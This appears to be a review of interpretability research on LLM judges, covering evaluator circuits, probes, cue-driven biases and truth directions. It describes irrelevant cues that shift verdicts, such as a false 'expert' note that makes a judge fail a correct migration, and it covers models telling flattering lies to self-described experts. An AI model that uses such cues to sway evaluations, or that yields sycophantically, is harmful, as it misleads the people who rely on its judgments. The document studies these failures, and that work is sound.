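Several findings fit this account. Different tasks share many components. In Gemma-3-12B, 61% of the components in either the grammar or the inference circuit belong to both, and the figure for grammar and helpfulness is 49%. When the researchers read intermediate states with the logit lens, the evaluator's top tokens included "confirm", "identical" and "perfectly". The states split into numbers for ratings and words such as "true" for labels only near the output.

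Steering gave causal evidence. The researchers calculated the average difference between good and bad grammar cases at the evaluator's components. Adding twice that difference while Qwen2.5-7B rated inferences raised its average expected rating from 2.75 to 4.94. In cross-task tests on Gemma-3-12B, random pushes of the same size lowered the ratings in all 20 runs, so the effect depends on the direction of the push, not just its size.

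But the circuits don't divide neatly into two stages. Of the 17 attention heads that the researchers analyzed in Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, three are shared, nine belong only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit. The three shared heads are in layers 45, 46 and 47, at the end of the network, while some of the supposed formatters are as early as layer 6. The shared heads mostly pass information from the end of the instruction to the position where the rating will appear, which looks more like transmission than evaluation. The evaluator is defined as everything that both circuits need, so it includes any shared components that only read the sentence or relay information.

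The shared MLPs come earlier and are better candidates for doing the evaluation. But from layer 25 on, the strongest features in the circuit's MLPs mostly indicate that the next token will be a number. So the model is already preparing its answer format in the layers that are supposed to form a judgment independent of format.

Where in the network a decision forms also seems to depend on the judge's task. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that when a judge chose between two answers, patching could flip the choice starting 58% of the way through the network. When a judge scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed only in the last tenth.

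### Moving a judgment from one format to another

If the evaluator's output doesn't depend on the answer format, it should still work in another format. To test this, Feldhus and colleagues took the evaluator's activations from a rating prompt with a good case, which the model had rated above 4. They placed these in a label prompt with a bad case, which the model would normally answer negatively. The table shows how often the verdict flipped to "Yes", or to "Entailment" on the inference task.

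| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100%* | 91.7%* | 25.0%* | 14.9% | 0% |
| Inference | 99.1% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Similarity | 100% | 5.1% | – | 50.0% | 96.8% |
| Sentiment | 66.4% | 31.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Helpfulness | 100% | 41.2% | 22.2%* | 7.7%* | 5.3%* |

*An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs, and a dash marks a combination without a result.*

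In Qwen2.5-7B, the transfer worked almost perfectly on inference, similarity and helpfulness (84 to 324 pairs each). The model never printed "5", so the label prompt still determined the form of the answer. The transfer mostly failed elsewhere, and in 11 of the 24 combinations fewer than one in ten verdicts flipped.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters. They argue that when several labels compete, the transferred signal spreads over all of them and none dominates. Inference has three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral). In Gemma-3-27B, the late layers give the strongest of these only 2.7 times the weight of the weakest, compared with 19 times for similarity, where the transfer succeeds. They also think formatters for open-ended tasks are more selective in larger models.

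The paper's own flip rates fit this explanation poorly. Qwen2.5-7B flips 99.1% of inference verdicts even though that task has three labels. Qwen2.5-14B flips only 5.1% of similarity verdicts and Gemma-3-27B flips no grammar verdicts, although both tasks ask for a yes or no. Model size doesn't explain the Gemma results either. The larger Gemma model flips more sentiment verdicts than the smaller one (1.1% versus 0) but fewer helpfulness verdicts (5.3% versus 7.7%), and the helpfulness figures come from very few pairs.

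A rival explanation is that the evaluator is also partly format-specific, so its activations from a rating prompt have little effect in a label prompt. Feldhus and colleagues consider this but favor their own account, partly because a direction found on one task can steer the ratings on another. However, both tasks in that test used ratings. When they took a direction from yes/no prompts about similarity and added it during rating prompts, the effect largely disappeared. The biggest gain was 0.43 points, in Llama-3.1-8B, where a direction from grammar ratings had added almost two points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the expected rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08. If the direction encoded a judgment independent of format, the ratings should have gone up, because the rating formatter was working.

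The reverse transfer also supports the rival explanation. The researchers placed evaluator activations from confident "Yes" prompts into rating prompts with low ratings. They predicted that the signal would spread over the five rating tokens without settling on one, and consistent with this, the printed ratings rarely changed. But an even spread from 1 to 5 would bring the expected rating to 3. The ratings started between 1.0 and 2.4, and the average moved by less than 0.3 points in 21 of the 24 combinations, which suggests that little of the judgment was transferred.

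The evidence for a format-independent evaluator is therefore good in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only for transfer from ratings to labels. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because every label prompt called for an affirmative answer when the case was good. The transferred activations might carry the judgment that the case is good or only a tendency to answer affirmatively, and tokens such as "confirm" are consistent with both. A reversed question, such as "Is this sentence ungrammatical?", would distinguish the two. A transferred judgment of good grammar should produce "No", while a tendency to answer affirmatively should produce "Yes".

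### Is there a separate module for judging?

Feldhus and colleagues also claim that in four of the five models the evaluator is a specialized system, largely separate from the model's knowledge. To test this, they ablated the evaluator and measured accuracy on knowledge questions. As a control, they ablated random sets of the same size from outside the evaluator.

Removing the evaluator (one attention head and nine MLPs) from Qwen2.5-7B lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical medicine from 78% to 48%, while random ablation lowered it to 20%. Removing the evaluator also reduced accuracy less than random ablation did in Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 47%, compared with 22% for random ablation. But in Gemma-3-12B, removing the evaluator reduced accuracy more, from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% for random ablation.

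In the smaller models, removing the evaluator damages knowledge a lot, though less than removing random components does. This comparison favors the claim that the evaluator is a separate module, because the random ablation had in effect broken the model. Its score of 20% is no better than guessing on questions with four options. The random sets could include early MLPs on which all later layers depend. In Qwen2.5-14B, where each ablation removed only two MLPs, the clinical scores after random ablation had a standard deviation of 31 points, so the damage depended heavily on which two were drawn. In Gemma-3-27B, neither kind of ablation changed these scores much.

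Showing that the evaluator is specialized requires what psychologists call a double dissociation. Removing the evaluator should impair judgment and mostly spare knowledge, and removing other components should mostly spare judgment. The second result is missing. In their appendix on judgment, Feldhus and colleagues describe a different procedure, replacing the evaluator's edges one after another with values from the corrupted prompt until accuracy collapsed. They mention no random control there. They had also selected these edges for carrying the difference between good and bad cases, so replacing them was very likely to reduce accuracy. A random ablation that reduces medical knowledge to guessing would probably ruin judgment too. If it does, the collapse of judgment is no reason to call the evaluator a specialized module.

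Other results from the same experiments are evidence against such a module. Removing the evaluator reduced the share of simple factual statements that Qwen2.5-7B completed correctly from 44.7% to 4.7%, about as low as after random ablation (3.4%). Gemma-3-27B, one of the four supposedly modular models, fell from 59% to 46% on this test when the evaluator was removed, but scored 62% after random ablation.

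The same ablation barely affected how well Qwen2.5-7B labeled claims true or false. It scored 81.5% with the evaluator and 84% without it. Marking a claim true or false is also a judgment, though Feldhus and colleagues treat the task as a test of knowledge, so a general module for judging should have mattered here. The components they found are important for ratings, but the case for a separate faculty of judgment is weak.

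### Getting more out of a judge than its printed rating

A judge model can compute more than it prints, even without a separate module. To measure how much the printed rating leaves out, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve models rate each response ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. The most stable models gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time, and the least stable 40–50%.

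The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On a 5-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a strictly higher rating in 50.1% of pairs. It gave both responses the same rating in another 42.5%, so counting ties as correct raised its agreement with GPT-4 to 92.6%. A 10-point scale reduced the ties to 27.1%.

Girrbach and colleagues tried three replacements for the printed rating: the expected rating, the probability of "yes" when they asked the model whether the response was good, and a linear probe on the activations at the position where the rating would appear. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method scored the preferred response higher, averaged across ten benchmarks. They broke ties between printed ratings at random.

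| Judge | Printed rating (1–10) | Expected rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

These methods take the rating from different points in the judge's computation. The expected rating is calculated from the output probabilities, after any formatter has acted, so its advantage over the printed rating shows what is lost when the judge prints a single digit. Much of that advantage probably comes from breaking ties. But in Llama 3.3 70B, the expected rating did no better than the printed one on benchmarks that compare a judge's ratings with reference ratings from people or GPT-4 (correlations of 0.60 and 0.61).

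The probe reads the model's activations before it answers, which helps when the output probabilities are unusable. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, doesn't follow prompts that ask for only a number or only "yes" or "no", but a probe on its activations still reaches 0.73.

If formatters distort a good assessment, reading the assessment before it reaches them should match human labels clearly better. Feldhus and colleagues compared such readings with human labels for similarity, sentiment and helpfulness in their five models. The expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their output probabilities, correlated better with the labels than the printed rating did in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. In 13 of 15, it also correlated better than a reading from a direction inside the evaluator that they had trained to reproduce the model's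 own ratings. For ratings, most of the avoidable loss seems to come from printing one digit, and anyone with access to the output probabilities can avoid it by using the expected rating.

Other researchers do find better information in earlier layers. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the middle-to-upper layers often match human judgments better than the final layer does. Its method combines the scores of the rating tokens across layers without retraining the model. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that even small models that write poorly encode a good deal about the quality of a text.

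Mukherjee and Sitaram found no such advantage when judges scored two sets of Indian-language responses one at a time against a rubric. The best earlier layer beat the final layer for 52% of judges on one set and 50% on the other, about what would be expected by chance. They suggest that internal readings help only when the error arises at the output stage, for example when a judge's bias toward long answers overrides what it has encoded about their quality.

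Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested probes on separate criteria in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with 27 billion parameters, rated 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The researchers trained probes on expert ratings of 1,280 of the summaries and tested them on the other 320. The probes agreed with the experts better than the models' own scores did in seven of eight comparisons. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the probes for Gemma 3 reached 0.68 on coherence and 0.56 on fluency, compared with 0.50 and −0.42 for the model's own scores.

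The models may have reported their fluency assessments accurately but applied a different standard from the experts, so the fluency result doesn't show that Gemma 3 reached the right verdict and then misreported it. The rubric in its prompt asked for text without formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case. A judge who took the rubric literally would mark down summaries that the experts considered fluent. Crowd workers disagreed with the experts almost as much (−0.39). The probes could learn the experts' standard from 1,280 examples. Haldar and colleagues made the comparison fairer by also fitting the judges' own output to the expert ratings, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

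They also tested whether a judge applies each criterion separately or uses one general measure of quality. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and selected the features that tracked the expert ratings on each criterion. In Gemma 3, the features selected for the same criterion from two halves of the data overlapped by 86%, while those selected for different criteria overlapped by 62%. In Qwen 3.5, the figures were 83% and 40%.

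Haldar and colleagues conclude that the judges distinguish the criteria. But they chose each criterion's features by their fit with expert ratings. Those ratings differ between criteria, so the chosen features could differ even if the model ignored the rubric. A better test would measure the coherence features while the model is rating fluency. If they are just as active and track coherence just as well, the model is encoding properties of the summary regardless of which criterion it is asked to apply.

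## How irrelevant cues change a verdict

A short note beneath an unchanged answer can lower the score a judge gives it by more than a point. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such effects in seven judges, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, had other models answer them, and added seven kinds of surface cue to the answers, each with a favorable and an unfavorable version.

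One question asks where a man is if he is lying on soft moss and looking up at trees. The original answer explains in three sentences that he is in a forest. The altered versions give the same answer, but one begins with "GPT-2:", another has "[citation needed]" after two claims, and a third ends with a note that only 19% of previous reviewers rated it high-quality. The judges scored each version on its own, from 1 to 10. The table shows the average changes in score for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84.

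| Cue | Favorable version | Change | Unfavorable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Most reviewers liked the answer | −0.46 | Most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Author | Member of a well-regarded group | −0.19 | Known extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | A reference added | +0.02 | Claims marked as unsupported | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Slightly shorter | −0.60 |
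| Editing | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | Raw AI output, unreviewed | −0.57 |
| Model name | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |

All seven judges penalized unfavorable cues far more than they rewarded favorable ones. For unfavorable cues, Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, ranged from −0.35 for GPT-4.1 to −0.65 for Qwen3-14B. For favorable cues, it was at most 0.16, even excluding the two kinds that backfired. The judges had room to give higher scores, because a strict prompt kept the average for unaltered answers between 5 and 6. Writing out its reasoning first barely reduced GPT-4.1's average penalty, which was 0.35 points with reasoning and 0.36 without.

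Even a consensus note saying that most reviewers liked the answer lowers the score by 0.46 points, so part of the 1.56-point penalty may be a reaction to any mention of reviewers. The other 1.10 points depend on what the reviewers supposedly thought.

### Cues that could be evidence

These penalties are biases only if the cues are irrelevant, which is debatable for some of them. Someone who can't check an answer has reason to care that most reviewers found it unhelpful. To address this, Xu and colleagues had graduate students compare 250 pairs of answers for each of four cues: consensus, citations, author and editing. The students rated the two versions as practically equal, with average overall quality scores between 2.96 and 2.99 on a scale where 3 means no difference.

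But the students compared the versions side by side and could see that the answer was the same, while the judges were given only one version at a time. A fairer comparison would have people score single answers, some with notes and some without. The judges may also not have been given the question. The paper defines a judge's input as a question and an answer, but the prompt templates it prints have a slot only for the answer. If the question was missing, it was more reasonable to rely on the note.

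Expert opinion raises the same problem. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to multiple-choice exam questions saying that a certain person thought a certain option was right. The models had to answer the questions, not judge someone else's answer, but the experiment isolates the effect of authority well. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of one set of medical questions right without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points when attributed to a first-year medical student and by 36 when attributed to a board-certified physician. A correct suggestion from the physician raised it by 38.

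Deferring to the physician is reasonable for a model that gets barely half the questions right, since a real physician would probably do better. It is also risky, because anyone can type the word "physician" into a prompt. Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others. But they didn't test whether reasoning helps, because they took each answer directly from the probabilities of the options, without letting the models reason first.

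Deference is harder to defend when the judge has already checked the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with database access confirms that a migration moved all 200 rows correctly. If the prompt contains a false note from an "expert" who pre-screened the run, the judge still confirms the 200 rows but fails the run. Labels that don't mention an expert can also change verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini favored responses labeled as new (2025) over those labeled as old (1950). On one benchmark, swapping these labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%.

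### Steering a judge toward bias and back

To see what a cue does inside a judge, Xu and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt for an answer with the cue and the same answer without it:

Δh = h_cue − h_base.

They kept only pairs in which the cue moved the score by at least 2 points in the expected direction. From these pairs they computed a bias direction v, for example by taking the main axis along which the differences vary or by training a classifier to separate the two groups of activations and using its weights.

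They then added the direction to the activations for unaltered answers. If the direction captures the cue's effect, scores should fall even without the note. As controls, they added random directions and the directions of other cues at the same strength. The table shows how far the scores of Llama-3.1-8B moved, measured as the smallest average change in points needed to turn one distribution of scores into the other.

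| Unfavorable cue | Cue in the text | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Editing | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The researchers also steered in reverse for three of the cues, subtracting the direction while the judge scored answers that carried the cue. This moved the scores 52–62% of the way back to the originals, and 45–54% of the way for pairs they had not used to find the direction.

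The bias directions therefore influence the scores, and the random controls rule out the explanation that any push of this size would do the same. But steering doesn't reproduce what happens when a judge reads a note. The researchers tuned the strength to move the scores as far as possible within certain limits, so the scores moved about twice as far as they did with the cue in the text. The largest effects also came from layers 30 and 31 of a 32-layer model, which do little except turn the state into a score. Steering there could lower the printed score without changing the model's assessment of the answer. This objection applies less to the reverse steering, which worked best between layers 24 and 29.

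It is also unclear how much of a bias direction is specific to bias. Using another cue's direction had about two fifths of the effect of using a cue's own, so the directions have something in common. Because the researchers selected pairs with large drops in score, the common part may only encode that the model is about to give a low score. They could check this by computing a direction from answers with real mistakes. If that direction moved the scores as much as another cue's direction did, the common part would not be specific to irrelevant cues.

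Xu and colleagues claim only that changing the direction is enough to change how biased the judge's scores are. They don't claim that the bias normally arises only through this direction, and their results don't show that the judge uses it without intervention.

The directions can also help predict unfair scores. The researchers measured how far a judge's activations lie along them and used this to predict whether a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used for fitting, the AUC was 0.82, meaning that the predictor ranked a random case with a lowered score above a random case without one 82% of the time. GPT-4o-mini reached about 0.63 from the text alone, but it had not been trained for the task, while the other predictor had been trained on this judge's earlier scores. A text classifier trained on those scores would show how much of the gap is due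 to the activations.

### Position and length

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect the verdict. In a simple model, the judge picks the first answer if

d + b > 0,

where d is how much better the judge finds the first answer and b is a bonus for coming first. After a swap, d changes its sign but b doesn't. The judge then picks the same position both times whenever b is larger than d, ignoring signs. With a bonus of 0.5, the order decides between answers that differ by 0.3 but not between answers that differ by 2.

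This may be one reason why recent findings on position bias seem to conflict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, report that order hardly affects five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had to choose between two summaries picked the same position in both orders for between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. Summaries of the same text are often close in quality, so even a small bonus for one position can decide many verdicts.

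The judges also differ in their position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates almost none for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a set of summaries. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the order affected 908 comparisons, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever summary came second both times.

According to Lukassen and colleagues, a claim that most people prefer the worse answer also no longer biases any of the five 2026 models. The large consensus effects in Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be weak evidence about the newest judges, although that experiment used single answers instead of pairs. Emotional tone and fake citations still affect verdicts.

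Padding the better answer with extra words also changed verdicts in all five, more often than repeating the same prompt did. However, both answers in that test were correct and complete, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. Padding reduces that advantage, so a judge that switches to the other answer may be right rather than biased.

There is a simple remedy for position bias but not for length bias. Suppose the judge also gives a bonus c for each extra word, and the first answer is L words longer. Its preference for that answer is d + cL + b in one order and d + cL − b in the other. The average is

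d + cL,

so the position bonus cancels out and the length bonus stays. This matters most when the longer answer is the worse one.

### When the better-looking answer is worse

The adversarial part of the benchmark LLMBar consists of pairs in which the answer that looks better is actually worse. Mukherjee and Sitaram gave these pairs to 50 judges in both orders and averaged the results. The verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, less often than random guessing would. The same judges reached a median of 89% on the benchmark's easy pairs.

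Agreement was slightly higher, at 48.3%, with only one order. Position bias made some of those verdicts random, and a random verdict is right half the time. Averaging over both orders removed position bias, so the preference for longer and more polished answers decided more of the cases.

The judges' activations gave a very different result. A probe trained on them with some of the human labels matched 84.6% of the remaining labels. But the probe might have learned little more than to pick the shorter answer, since a rule that always does so scores 79.9% on this test. Its accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the activations encoded which answer was better when the verdicts were wrong.

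Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed from the activations whatever a regression could predict from nine surface features, such as length, position and formatting. A probe trained on what remained reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. On pairs in which length did not indicate the better answer, the probe reached 68.4%, while the verdicts reached 48.2%.

The comparison on balanced pairs is the most informative because the probe and the verdict are scored on the same cases, and length can't help either of them. The gap there is about 20 percentage points, half of what the headline figures suggest. This is still an approximation, because unmeasured surface features may help the probe, and the regression may remove real information about quality where quality and length are correlated.

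The gap is much smaller on most other benchmarks. The table gives agreement with human labels, averaged over the 50 judges. Its second column shows how well a classifier does using only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
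| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

A probe tends to improve more on the verdict when length predicts the human label better (a rank correlation of 0.90, measured with a simpler probe than the one in the table). Mukherjee and Sitaram use this pattern to judge when a model contains useful information that its output doesn't show. But where length predicts the labels, a probe trained on those labels can also improve by learning about length. On RewardBench 2, a probe trained after the surface controls were applied beat the shuffled labels by only about 9 percentage points. On the last four benchmarks, running the judge in both orders does nearly as well as the probe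 or better, without any human labels.

Internal readings gave no advantage when judges scored single Indian-language responses. Their account would explain this, since there was no second answer to compare for length or position, but the results hardly support it. Each set had only 80 human scores, and these had almost no correlation with either the judges' own scores (−0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other) or the probes' (0.017 and −0.053). The internal readings may have contained nothing that was missing from the output, but it is equally possible that the models couldn't assess these responses at all.

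### Where position and length act inside a judge

In comparisons, the activations determine the verdict well before a researcher can read it from them. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each pair in both orders and patched the residual stream at the last position from one run into the other. In the median judge, patching could flip the verdict starting 58% of the way through the network, but the logit lens and a trained variant of it first showed the final verdict at 91%. In a 40-layer model, that is roughly layer 23 versus layer 36. In 34 of 39 judges, patching worked at an earlier depth than reading did. These depths are approximate because the researchers tried only ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

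A few attention heads account for much of the position bias. Ablating the most important ones reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Ablating heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others, so their effect is not limited to the benchmark used to select them.

Length bias lies along a direction in the residual stream. Erasing this direction changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias the other way, but did not change agreement with the human labels.

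Most of the biased effect (82%) is indirect. A component in the middle of the network writes something into the residual stream, and later components, mostly MLPs, turn it into a preference. Ranking components by their direct effect on the output easily misses those that act through later ones, and this ranking matched the ranking from ablation poorly. Direct effects were largest at layer 30, while ablation had its largest effect at layer 18. Someone who relied on direct effects to repair a judge would probably change the wrong layers.

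### Does the probe find a judgment or build one?

The probe's success on LLMBar has two possible explanations. The judge may have assessed the answers correctly before length or polish overrode that assessment. Or it may have encoded many facts, such as the answers' topic and what the instruction asked for, without combining them into the right verdict. In that case, the probe would have learned from the human labels how to combine them.

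An analogy shows why the second explanation should be taken seriously. Suppose a clerk takes detailed notes on a pile of essays but doesn't grade them. A statistician could use the notes, along with an examiner's grades for half the essays, to fit a formula that predicts the examiner's other grades well. The notes contain the necessary information, but the standard comes from the examiner, and the clerk hasn't judged anything.

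Erasing the length direction didn't bring the verdicts closer to the human labels. It should have if the model had made a correct assessment and length alone had overridden it. The result is therefore evidence against an overridden judgment, although other cues, such as a confident tone, could still have overridden a correct assessment.

Probes also transfer poorly between benchmarks. One trained on LLMBar lost 29 percentage points on RewardBench 2. When the researchers trained probes on seven benchmarks and tested them on the eighth, the probe beat the verdict in only one of eight cases. These failures count more against the probes than against the existence of a general representation of which answer is better. Such a representation should be decodable in the same way on every benchmark, as Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief. But even if judges had one, a probe that relies on length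 would fail on a benchmark where length relates differently to quality.

Transfer between judges was slightly better. A probe trained on 49 judges and applied to the remaining one beat that judge's verdicts on LLMBar by 8 percentage points on average, but did slightly worse than them on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. This suggests different models encode similar information about the LLMBar answers, but it doesn't show that they reach the right verdict internally, because the probe still learned the standard from human labels for this benchmark.

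The best evidence for a hidden judgment comes from a simpler probe, whose only input from each layer is how strongly the logit lens shows the judge leaning toward one answer. These leanings are much closer to a verdict than raw activations are. The probe reached 75.8% on LLMBar, and 61.0% after the surface controls. But averaging the leanings across all layers gave only 46.1%, so the probe needed the human labels to learn how much weight to give each layer. Because the judge is usually wrong on this test, training on the labels could even have led the probe to reverse some of the leanings.

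Mukherjee and Sitaram avoid saying that the judge "knows" the right answer, and their results justify that caution. The judge's activations contain information that would help it choose correctly, but nobody has shown that it had already made the correct choice internally. A stronger test would train the probe only on ordinary pairs in which neither length nor polish favors the better answer, and then apply it to the adversarial pairs. The probe could not then learn from the labels that length or polish signals a worse answer. If it still picked the better answers, and steering along its direction moved the judge's verdicts toward them, the more likely explanation would be that the judge had made the correct choice internally but the irrelevant cues overrode it.

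## How models represent truth, plausibility and logical validity

When a model marks a claim "true", it may be responding to whether the claim is correct or only to how likely it sounds. True claims usually sound more likely than false ones, since people write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Australia". To tell which the model is responding to, researchers need cases where a likely-sounding sentence is false or an unlikely-sounding one is true. If models track only plausibility, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim, they should fail on such cases.

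### Finding a truth direction

To find a truth direction, researchers typically give a model many true and false statements, record the activations at the last token of each, and subtract one average from the other:

v = μ_true − μ_false.

Researchers then rank new statements by how far the model's activations for them lie along the truth direction v. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who did much to establish this approach, found that truth directions learned on one topic also work on others, and that moving the activations along these directions makes models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

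The wording of the statements can affect what a truth direction captures. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used pairs that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Both end in a full stop, so any difference at the last token must come from what the model has computed about the sentence. Without the full stop, the last tokens would be "star" and "planet", and the direction could reflect the words themselves. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, a direction computed from such pairs had an AUC of 0.94 on well-known facts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC fell to 0.79 on more obscure facts, only about a third of which the model could complete correctly.

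Negation helps separate truth from familiarity. "Paris is not in France" contains a familiar pairing of words but is false, so a direction that encoded only which words go together would rank false negated statements above true ones. That happened in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the result depends on the layer. Directions learned from affirmative statements ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 of 32, but correctly in the middle layers. By then the model has taken the word "not" into account, so the direction can't merely record which words go together. The failures on negation that Herrmann and Levinstein reported may partly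 reflect the choice of layer.

### How predicting text could teach a model to track truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a model trained only to predict text might encode truth. It proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most pages to say that the Earth is flat. A model that tracks whether the text so far is true can therefore predict the rest better.

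They tested this with a tiny transformer and sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example is "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is reading saves the model an average of

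H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even when 99% of the training sequences were true, the model learned to encode truth, but only after it had learned the facts. It memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches and predicted them confidently even after a false first pair. A direction separating true from false sequences appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model became less confident in the memorized answer after a false pair. No such direction appeared when all the training sequences were true.

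Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the model does this. Attention combines what the model has stored about the subject with the attribute that just appeared in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel out and leave a short vector; otherwise the vector is longer. A normalization step then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies whatever else the short vector contains, including the prediction of the next attribute. The model therefore predicts the next attribute more confidently after a true pair.

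Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Putting two false sentences before a statement, instead of two true ones, made the correct final word about 4.6 times less likely. Steering the model along the difference between true and false statements tended to make the correct word more likely again.

The toy model shows that next-token training can produce a truth direction, but Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that large models acquire theirs the same way. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. They used articles in which annotators had labeled each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something in between. Pairs of events labeled as certain not to have happened appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels are based on what the article reports, not on whether its sentences are true. In "nobody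 was killed", the killing is labeled as an event that didn't happen, although the sentence may well be true.

In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in training, so a model that learned truth this way would encode a widespread misconception as true. The mechanism could explain how a model comes to track the most common claims in its training text, but not how it could detect when those claims are wrong.

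### One truth direction or several?

Models might represent different kinds of truth along different directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical ("I told the jury the correct information"). For each kind, they trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations and tested them on the other kinds.

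Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and also worked well on the other four. Statements about fictional characters such as Frodo don't describe real events, so probes that transfer to fiction can't be detecting only whether a statement matches the real world. They could be detecting whether a statement meets the standard that applies to it, or whether it agrees with most of the model's training text on the subject.

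The probes did barely better than chance on two further sets, with AUCs of about 0.55. The first set contained flattering lies. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie.

In the second set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would score close to 0 here, and one that tracked whether a statement met the user's expectation would score close to 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither. A probe trained on this set scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, which suggests that it partly tracked literal truth in reverse.

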